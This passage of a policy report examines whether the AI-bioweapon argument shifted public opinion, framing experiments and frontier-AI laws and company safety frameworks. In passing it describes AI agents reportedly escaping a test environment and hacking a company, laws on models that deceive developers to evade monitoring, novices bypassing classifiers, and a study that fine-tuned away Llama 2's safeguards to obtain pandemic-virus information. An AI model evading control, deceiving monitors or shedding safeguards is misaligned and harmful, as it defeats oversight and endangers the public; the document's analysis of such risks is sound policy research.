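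Misuse's lead over loss of control is also less clear in the open-ended answers. In Pew's survey, control was the more common answer. Civiqs used narrower categories: 12% worried about a lack of control and regulation and 8% about autonomous AI, for a total of 20%, while 14% mentioned malicious use and 8% deepfakes and fraud, for a total of 22%. Such a small gap could easily depend on how the researchers sorted the answers, especially since "control" often meant weak regulation rather than a machine escaping.

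A smaller study suggests that the subject rarely comes up, even when people search for worries about AI. Before surveying 403 Americans in October 2025, researchers at Clearer Thinking compiled a list of 16 such worries from the internet. Travis M.'s *Study Report* shows that the list included armed drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves, but not biological weapons. Nor are biological weapons among the four notable omissions the report identifies, which include the environmental impact of data centres. Participants were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The survey is too small to be a good guide to national opinion, but the list is decent evidence of which worries were circulating online.

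Many people agree that AI could help make weapons when pollsters ask, but hardly anyone raises it unprompted. This was still true at the end of 2025, after more than two years of testimony, demonstrations and headlines. The open-ended surveys predate the events of 2026, including the Anthropic disclosure in September, so people might answer differently now.

### Support for rules that mention bioweapons

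The most detailed questions about regulation come from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body that favours stricter rules. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its paper, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that 78% preferred mandatory "guardrails" on the most advanced models, while 8% preferred no regulation.

The question described guardrails against extreme risks, with two examples, people making bioweapons with AI and AI escaping human control. Because it included both, the results don't show which one people were responding to, or whether either affected their answers. The alternative was also extreme, with users solely responsible for illegal activity and no additional regulation for developers.

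The full questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), allows a rough comparison. In one question, 59% supported government tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. In another, which named no weapon, 65% supported a formal safety review. In two forced-choice questions, 69% preferred a review that would look for bioweapons and similar threats over a focus on AI's opportunities, and 68% preferred a review like the one for new drugs over light-touch oversight.

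Mentioning bioweapons made no obvious difference to support. This is weak evidence, because the same people answered all the questions and each question included different objections. For instance, the question with 59% support included a warning about government influence over private companies. Testing the effect of the word "bioweapons" requires showing different versions of the same question to randomly chosen groups, as in framing experiments.

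A bigger problem for the bioweapon argument is that safety rules are popular without it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That survey ended in March 2026, well before that summer's warnings. If most people already want rules, a frightening example can win over few others. It could still make the issue feel more urgent, or influence the few hundred people who write laws.

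A clear majority supports required tests and safeguards, but there is more room to persuade people on stronger measures. A large minority supports a pause, and that share grows when the only alternative is doing nothing. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

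The institute's summary overstates some of its results. In one heading, the institute claims that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in its results 61% of Republicans supported government-led standards and 49% supported international coordination. The basic finding is still credible because Quinnipiac and Annenberg, which do not campaign for AI rules, also found large majorities for regulation.

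### What people remember of COVID-19

Advocates often use COVID-19 as a measure of how bad an engineered pandemic could be. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, July 2025) warned that an engineered agent could be "as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or potentially much worse". The comparison relies on people remembering the pandemic as something they badly want to avoid repeating.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to. The memory of COVID-19 ought to help with the last two problems, since almost everyone watched case numbers double and had their own life disrupted.

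However, people who remember COVID-19 don't necessarily fear another pandemic. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who called the coronavirus a major threat to the population's health fell from 67% in July 2020 to 20% in February 2024. That drop is reasonable given vaccines and milder infections, so it doesn't prove that people have stopped worrying about new pathogens. A better test is how people rank pandemics against other problems.

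Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Seismic is a non-profit that wants the public to push for responsible AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, notes that respondents rated "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI, and that they expected AI to do more good in that area than in any other.

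The post suggests that most people took the phrase to mean better healthcare in the next COVID-19. That seems right, since it fits what Americans say in other surveys. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else, and 57% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Advocates of the misuse version are therefore addressing many people who already associate AI with curing disease.

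Spending on preparedness is another sign that the memory of COVID-19 has had little effect. In March 2022, during the pandemic, President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. In August 2025, the health department under President Trump began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States.

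If the memory of COVID-19 did not protect money for vaccines, it seems unlikely to produce limits on AI, which are much less obviously connected to the pandemic. But safety tests cost taxpayers far less than stockpiles and vaccine factories, so a government could neglect preparedness and still regulate AI. The cuts also had more than one cause, since some politicians remembered the pandemic but had come to distrust the agencies and vaccines used to fight it.

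### How the memory differs by party

The pandemic left Americans with different grievances. In an October 2024 Pew survey, 72% said it had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together. Part of the split is over confidence in scientists. In April 2020, 85% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. By October 2024, the figures were 66% and 88%.

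Distrust has spread to both parties. KFF, a health research organisation, found that the share of people who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to about half in September 2025. Much of the decline was among Democrats, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary.

The public has to rely on virologists to judge whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous, and people who think experts exaggerated the danger of COVID-19 have reason to suspect they are exaggerating again. AI executives are even less likely to be believed. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. In Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

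Suspicion of laboratories, by contrast, makes the bioweapon argument easier to accept. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, 66% of Americans, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, said it was definitely or probably true that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory in China. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin, but the belief has political effects whether or not it is true. People who hold it already accept that human work on viruses can kill millions, which is one of the harder parts of the bioweapon argument to imagine.

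The same person can have both reactions. A Republican voter may dismiss a virologist's warning about chatbots and also want the government to shut down the virologist's experiments. That voter is a possible ally for biosecurity advocates, but sees the threat as a scientist with a government grant rather than a terrorist with a chatbot or a company that releases a model. The natural remedy for that threat is to restrict laboratories, as President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research did, which places no limits on AI models. The White House had already given official support to this view of the pandemic in April 2025, when it replaced the government's main COVID-19 website with a page arguing that the virus came from a laboratory.

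Advocates may have their best chance with such voters when they talk about security. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans supported government tests for national security dangers, compared with 56% of Democrats. But only 49% of Republicans supported international safety standards, even though that question also mentioned bioweapons. Republicans seem to have reacted to the proposed policy at least as much as to the threat.

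Repeatedly connecting AI to COVID-19 could also hurt the campaign for limits by drawing AI into partisan arguments about lockdowns and vaccine mandates, though no survey has tested this directly. AI is less partisan than most issues, but the parties already differ. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was large but the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans.

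### From worry to votes

None of these polls can show that anyone holds their opinion because of the bioweapon argument. Americans may fear misuse because of scams they have experienced, loss of control because of news about rogue agents, and both because of films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. As an example of AI killing everybody, he mentioned "Terminator" and said that people relate to it. One man's answer proves little, but the public knew stories of AI catastrophe long before anyone warned that AI could help cause a pandemic.

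To detect an effect, pollsters would at least need to ask the same question about biological attack before and after a major warning, which they have not done. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026 despite the alarming summer in between, which suggests that opinion moves slowly. But people could become much more afraid of an attack without changing their answer about daily life.

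Concern about AI also doesn't reliably turn into votes. Voters can only reward a party for its position on AI if they see a difference between the parties, and many don't. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. People can also support every sensible-sounding precaution in a survey, but in an election they have to weigh AI against prices, immigration and other issues.

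Data centres were the AI issue that became prominent in the 2026 midterm campaigns. Two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them, and 72% opposed one in their own community. People can see a data centre, blame it for their electricity bill and ask a candidate to block it. An AI-enabled pandemic would be far worse, but voters worried about one have no local facility to oppose.

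## Experiments on how framing changes opinion

An experiment can show whether a message changes people's minds, which a poll can't. Researchers decide at random who reads which message, then ask everyone the same questions. With enough people the groups start out nearly alike, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the message.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

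Critics such as Deborah Raji feared that warnings of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

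Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would react to the content rather than the writing.

The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make three or four look true even if all were false.

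Reading about AI catastrophe mostly did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the best evidence of distraction, but it fell just short of significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and a little more cautious than their title.

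This is evidence against one form of the narrowing hypothesis. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, more fear of extinction would have meant less fear of bias and job loss. By analogy, someone who becomes frightened of an AI-designed virus probably doesn't become less frightened of an AI system escaping control. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the experiments compared catastrophe with everyday harms, while the narrowing hypothesis is about two kinds of catastrophe. Concern about one catastrophe may be more likely to displace concern about the other, since a voter who hears that Congress has dealt with "catastrophic AI risk" may not distinguish between them.

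The experiments also measured the worries of ordinary people, who can worry about several things at once. But a congressional committee has to choose a subject for its next hearing, and the people drafting a bill have to bargain over every clause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

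A change in how much people worry also does not guarantee a change in the laws they want. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment asked about AI policies, but their article concentrates on how people rated the risks. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence warning that AI could end humanity. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, and one sentence is a weak message, but the three-point difference suggests that a warning may do little to change opinion.

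### Whether a campaign needs a named victim

Psychologists long believed that a particular victim moves people more than a statistic does, which they call the identifiable victim effect. This looks like a serious handicap for the pandemic argument, because the people an AI-enabled pandemic might kill are hypothetical.

The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007). They paid people $5 to fill in a short survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Some participants read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read figures about hunger in Africa. In one of the four studies, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the figures. Telling people about this bias reduced what they gave after reading about Rokia but did not increase what they gave after reading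 the figures.

Later evidence has been much weaker. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who has worked on replications of the effect, points out that the largest studies in the collection found almost no effect. One had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

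Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Feldman and his colleagues corrected for this, their estimate fell to 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated two of the 2007 studies online with about a thousand people and found no effect. The confidence interval ruled out the possibility that identifying the victim explained more than 0.3% of the variation. Participants only imagined donating, whereas Small and colleagues had asked people to give away money they had just earned. Because imagined donations cost them nothing, the online studies could have hidden a real difference. But a replication of another early experiment, with 2,003 Americans, also failed to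 find that people would contribute more to a single identified victim.

So the bioweapon argument probably loses little public support by having no named victims, at least if people respond to proposed laws much as they respond to requests for donations. That assumption is very uncertain, since a legislator who spends an hour with a bereaved parent has a very different experience from someone who reads a paragraph about Rokia.

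A more awkward problem is that the unnamed children in these experiments were as real as Rokia and just as hungry, whereas the victims of an AI-enabled pandemic may never exist. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study closer to this situation. People were more willing to compensate others who had lost money when the losers had already been chosen at random than when they were about to be. Participants learned nothing else about the losers in either case. The victims of a future pandemic haven't been determined yet, so this result would count against the campaign. But it comes from the same literature, in which the measured effect later shrank almost to nothing, and somebody in that study was certain to lose. Nobody has established how people respond to victims who are merely possible.

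Maier and colleagues suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims. If so, the 60 million deaths in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario may frighten an audience no more than six million would.

### Tests of rival messages

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a bioweapon message or a loss-of-control message and then measured their support for specific policies, though several studies come close.

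Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in between, with "modest engagement", and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

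If the weapons messages represent the misuse argument and the existential ones represent the takeover argument, campaigners were right to think misuse was more persuasive. Messages about jobs or children would have worked better still. But "weapons of mass destruction" covers more than biology, and three messages are a small sample of any theme. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. More importantly, every participant compared all the themes, and there was no control group. The test measured which messages people thought would persuade them, which may differ from what would change their minds. It also didn't ask about policies.

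In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned one of four texts to each participant, but he tested only 100 people, 20 of whom were his friends and family. The texts were experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high because Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their views, which encourages them to say yes.

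The loss-of-control story produced the largest average shift in support for regulation, 2.04 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.56 for the experts' warnings. With about 25 people per text, the differences among the four texts could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). None of the texts was mainly about bioweapons. Still, the story's result is a reason to doubt that loss of control is too abstract for the public to grasp.

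Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, found something similar in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to a script about AI as they heard it. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants then found the warnings much more believable, and many were horrified.

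Engagious did not assign the scripts at random and changed other parts of them between rounds, so the improvement could have several causes. Both scripts also combined misuse with loss of control. But the finding suggests that a real event may matter more than a familiar kind of harm. By August 2026, advocates could cite a real event involving loss of control, but they still had no attack to cite for the bioweapon argument.

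The focus groups also supported all six policies they heard about, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The comparison version has had even less testing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Everyone saw the same sentence, so the survey can't show whether mentioning pandemics helped. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agreed might not support specific policies, and that some who disagreed might.

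The mention of pandemics may even have put some people off. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of objectors rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while many argued that other threats were more imminent. Placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war encourages readers to rank the three. A simple experiment could test this by showing half the participants the full statement and the other half a version that stops before "alongside other societal-scale risks".

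### The missing experiment

The best test of the bioweapon argument would be a simple experiment that randomly divides people into three groups. One group would read a story based on the misuse version of the argument, another a story based on the takeover version, and the third nothing. The two stories should have the same length, style and death toll, so that the only important difference is whether a terrorist or the AI system is responsible.

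All participants would then say separately whether they supported synthesis screening, mandatory testing of AI models before release, and a pause in training more capable ones. Each question should mention a drawback of the policy, because support for safety rules is otherwise too high for a message to raise it much.

If the misuse group supported testing and a pause more than the group with no message, the argument would have increased support for frontier limits. If only support for screening rose, the argument would have increased support for biosecurity but not for limits on AI companies. If the misuse group supported a pause less than the group with no message, that would be the clearest evidence of narrowing. If its support was between that of the other two groups, campaigners would have gained support but chosen the weaker message.

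Since people can support all three policies at once, the researchers should also ask which one Congress should pass first. Otherwise they would miss a form of narrowing in which people still like the idea of a pause but now think DNA screening is more urgent.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect is worth finding. Suppose 30% of the group with no message supports a pause, about the share in Quinnipiac's poll, and the misuse version raises this to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

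*n* = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370 people,

or roughly 4,100 in all. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, and at that rate 4,100 would cost about $6,500. Longer texts and more questions might multiply the bill a few times. It would still be tiny beside the millions that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, so lack of money does not explain why the experiment is missing.

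The researchers should question the same people again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within days won't influence an election. They should also repeat the experiment with legislative aides, who help decide which clauses go into a bill. There are far fewer aides to recruit, so the researchers could detect only a large effect.

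## What laws and company safety policies took from the argument

A law about dangerous AI has to define the danger and specify what companies must do about it, so it gives some evidence of which parts of the bioweapon argument legislators accepted. In the United States, the biological part of the definition has changed little since 2023, but the duties have changed a lot, from a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models to voluntary testing.

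### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed the first major American policy of this kind two days before Kamala Harris spoke in London. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks included making it easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

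Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government published guidance on testing, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself. These provisions did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly, so the order is at level 2 on the scale of outcomes, a disclosure duty.

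The order's reporting duty began at 10²⁶ computing operations in training for most models, but at 10²³, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold addressed the danger from small specialised tools, but it fitted badly with the order's definition of the models it covered, which required broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. None of the state laws passed since has a lower threshold for biology.

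Most of the order's other biological provisions commissioned studies, including the one that became the National Academies' 2025 report, or dealt with synthetic DNA. The order also required the homeland security secretary to recommend rules for training and releasing risky models, and these recommendations could eventually have led to a limit on frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

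### Two bans on release that did not survive

California came close to a frontier limit in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to switch off models they directly controlled and to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The final bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a conditional ban that makes it a level 3 limit. Critical harm included mass casualties from CBRN weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

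California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's first objection has some merit in biology, where small specialised models can be dangerous. But it is an argument for a wider law, and a lower threshold like the one in Biden's order would have partly addressed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Although he rejected the proposed duty, he accepted that the danger was serious and agreed with Wiener that California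 could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

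Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the approval message in which she described this agreement. In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced the original provisions with a close copy of a weaker California law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

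The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were. It keeps the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and lowers the number of casualties needed to trigger it from 100 to just over 50.

### What the surviving state laws require

The California law that New York copied is SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would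 have to do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control therefore has a clause of its own, which it lacked in both of the bills that would have banned releases.

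The biological clause in SB 53 also differs from the one in Biden's order because it is about whether a model's help is at an expert's level, rather than how far the model lowers the barrier for non-experts. A model could score higher than virologists on a test and still leave novices unable to do the laboratory work, as happened in 2025, and it would look more dangerous under California's wording than under Biden's.

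SB 53 covers only general-purpose models trained on a broad range of data using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would normally miss specialised tools for designing viruses. This gap is odd in a law whose first example of catastrophe is help with weapons, and it suggests the drafters were thinking mainly about the big AI companies.

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what they do about them. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments. The law sets no minimum safety standard, so companies can choose their own thresholds, and the law remains at level 2. But large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model, breaking that promise is illegal until the company rewrites the framework and publishes its reasons.

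SB 53's incident-reporting rules are stricter about loss of control than about biology. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. This doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it. But the developer has to report an attempt to use a model for a biological weapon only if the attempt leads to actual harm or fits another reporting category. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would probably not have qualified. The law also requires large developers to explain how they manage models that get around oversight inside the company, before any customer has access.

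Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. The law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who will check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026), *Show Your Work*). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the law, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could do everything it promised, and an auditor could confirm it, while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

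New York's amended law and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. In the version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Because the three laws share so much wording, they are weak evidence that the legislatures reached the same view of bioweapons independently.

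### Europe and the 2026 federal order

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code specifies four such risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge these risks acceptable.

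Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply to companies either way. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. This is level 3, though companies propose their own criteria for what is acceptable, so much will depend on how often the Commission disagrees with them.

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing of AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, officials were to use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". Biology plays no part in that decision, so a model that could help someone start a pandemic would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Because participation is voluntary, the order falls below level 2.

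The table compares these texts as they stood in October 2026. "Partly" means a text covered harmful acts by an unsupervised model but did not list evading control separately in its definition of harm.

| Text | Biology in the definition | Loss of control in the definition | Main duty | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Yes | Report training plans and test results | 2 | Revoked in 2025 |
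| SB 1047, California | Yes | Partly | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | 3 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes | Partly | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | 3 | Replaced in 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Yes | Yes | Publish and follow a framework | 2 | In effect |
| RAISE Act, amended | Yes | Yes | Publish and follow a framework | 2 | From 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes | Yes | Publish and follow a framework, with yearly audits | 2 | From 2027, main duties from 2028 |
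| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes | Assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level | 3 | In effect |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Voluntary testing | Below 2 | Issued in June 2026 |

### How a biological threshold triggers safeguards

Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks are only as strict as the frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before any law required it, and biology has a prominent place in all three. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest example of how they work in practice:

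1. Anthropic set a threshold in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
2. It tested the new model, partly with the trial of written plans in which people using Opus 4 did better than people with only the internet.
3. It decided that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and treated that doubt as enough.
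4. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Tighter security makes it harder for thieves to steal the model's parameters.
5. It released the model.

The third step matters most to anyone worried about biological attack, because a company that waited for proof might wait until after an attack. Campaigners for a pause gain little because of the fifth step. Anthropic had already trained Opus 4, and the safeguards allowed the company to sell it. Most customers would never notice the safeguards, although a biologist with an innocent question might occasionally trigger one.

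OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses similar logic. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. The fixed year is sensible because otherwise each new model would look harmless next to the one before it. OpenAI first applied the biological High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. One automated monitor picks out conversations about biology, a second examines them for dangerous content, and OpenAI can ban users who seek it.

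OpenAI's High level requires safeguards before release, but only the higher "Critical" level also requires them during development. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can either help experts create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. An AI system would need the second ability in the takeover version of the argument.

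Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also has a threshold for help with CBRN weapons, with a separate "early warning" stage that gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. All three companies have other thresholds relevant to loss of control, such as the ability to automate AI research. But Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their stronger safeguards, in 2025, because of biological risks. This was probably partly because tests for biology were further along, and no test of whether a model would try to escape is as simple as a virology benchmark.

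These safeguards restrict what users can obtain and what thieves can steal, but do little to restrict development. They can slow a company slightly, because it has to build and test classifiers before a release. Some novices have also bypassed them with little difficulty.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Classifiers offer little protection on an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Biden's executive order addressed this by covering models with dangerous capabilities even if they came with safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in a 2023 CNAS commentary that users can easily train those safeguards away, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

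Anyone who accepts a biological threshold must therefore also accept that a developer should not release a model's weights if the model needs safeguards to be safe and the developer cannot prevent users from removing them. The misuse version of the argument came closest to a limit on release on this point.

Gopal and colleagues (2023) argued for such a limit in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Kevin Esvelt, who had helped with the test tube demonstration, was one of the researchers. They asked 17 people to pretend they wanted to obtain and release a pandemic virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version the researchers had retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain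 the virus. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would let more people acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were.

The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on open-weight models don't last. It is much weaker evidence that the models add to the danger, because nobody in the study tried to find the same information with a search engine. Mark Zuckerberg had made a similar objection when he told senators that such a guide was already on YouTube.

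In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the objection into a method for assessing marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to the danger from existing sources such as the internet. The paper says researchers should specify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show what the models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. It reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

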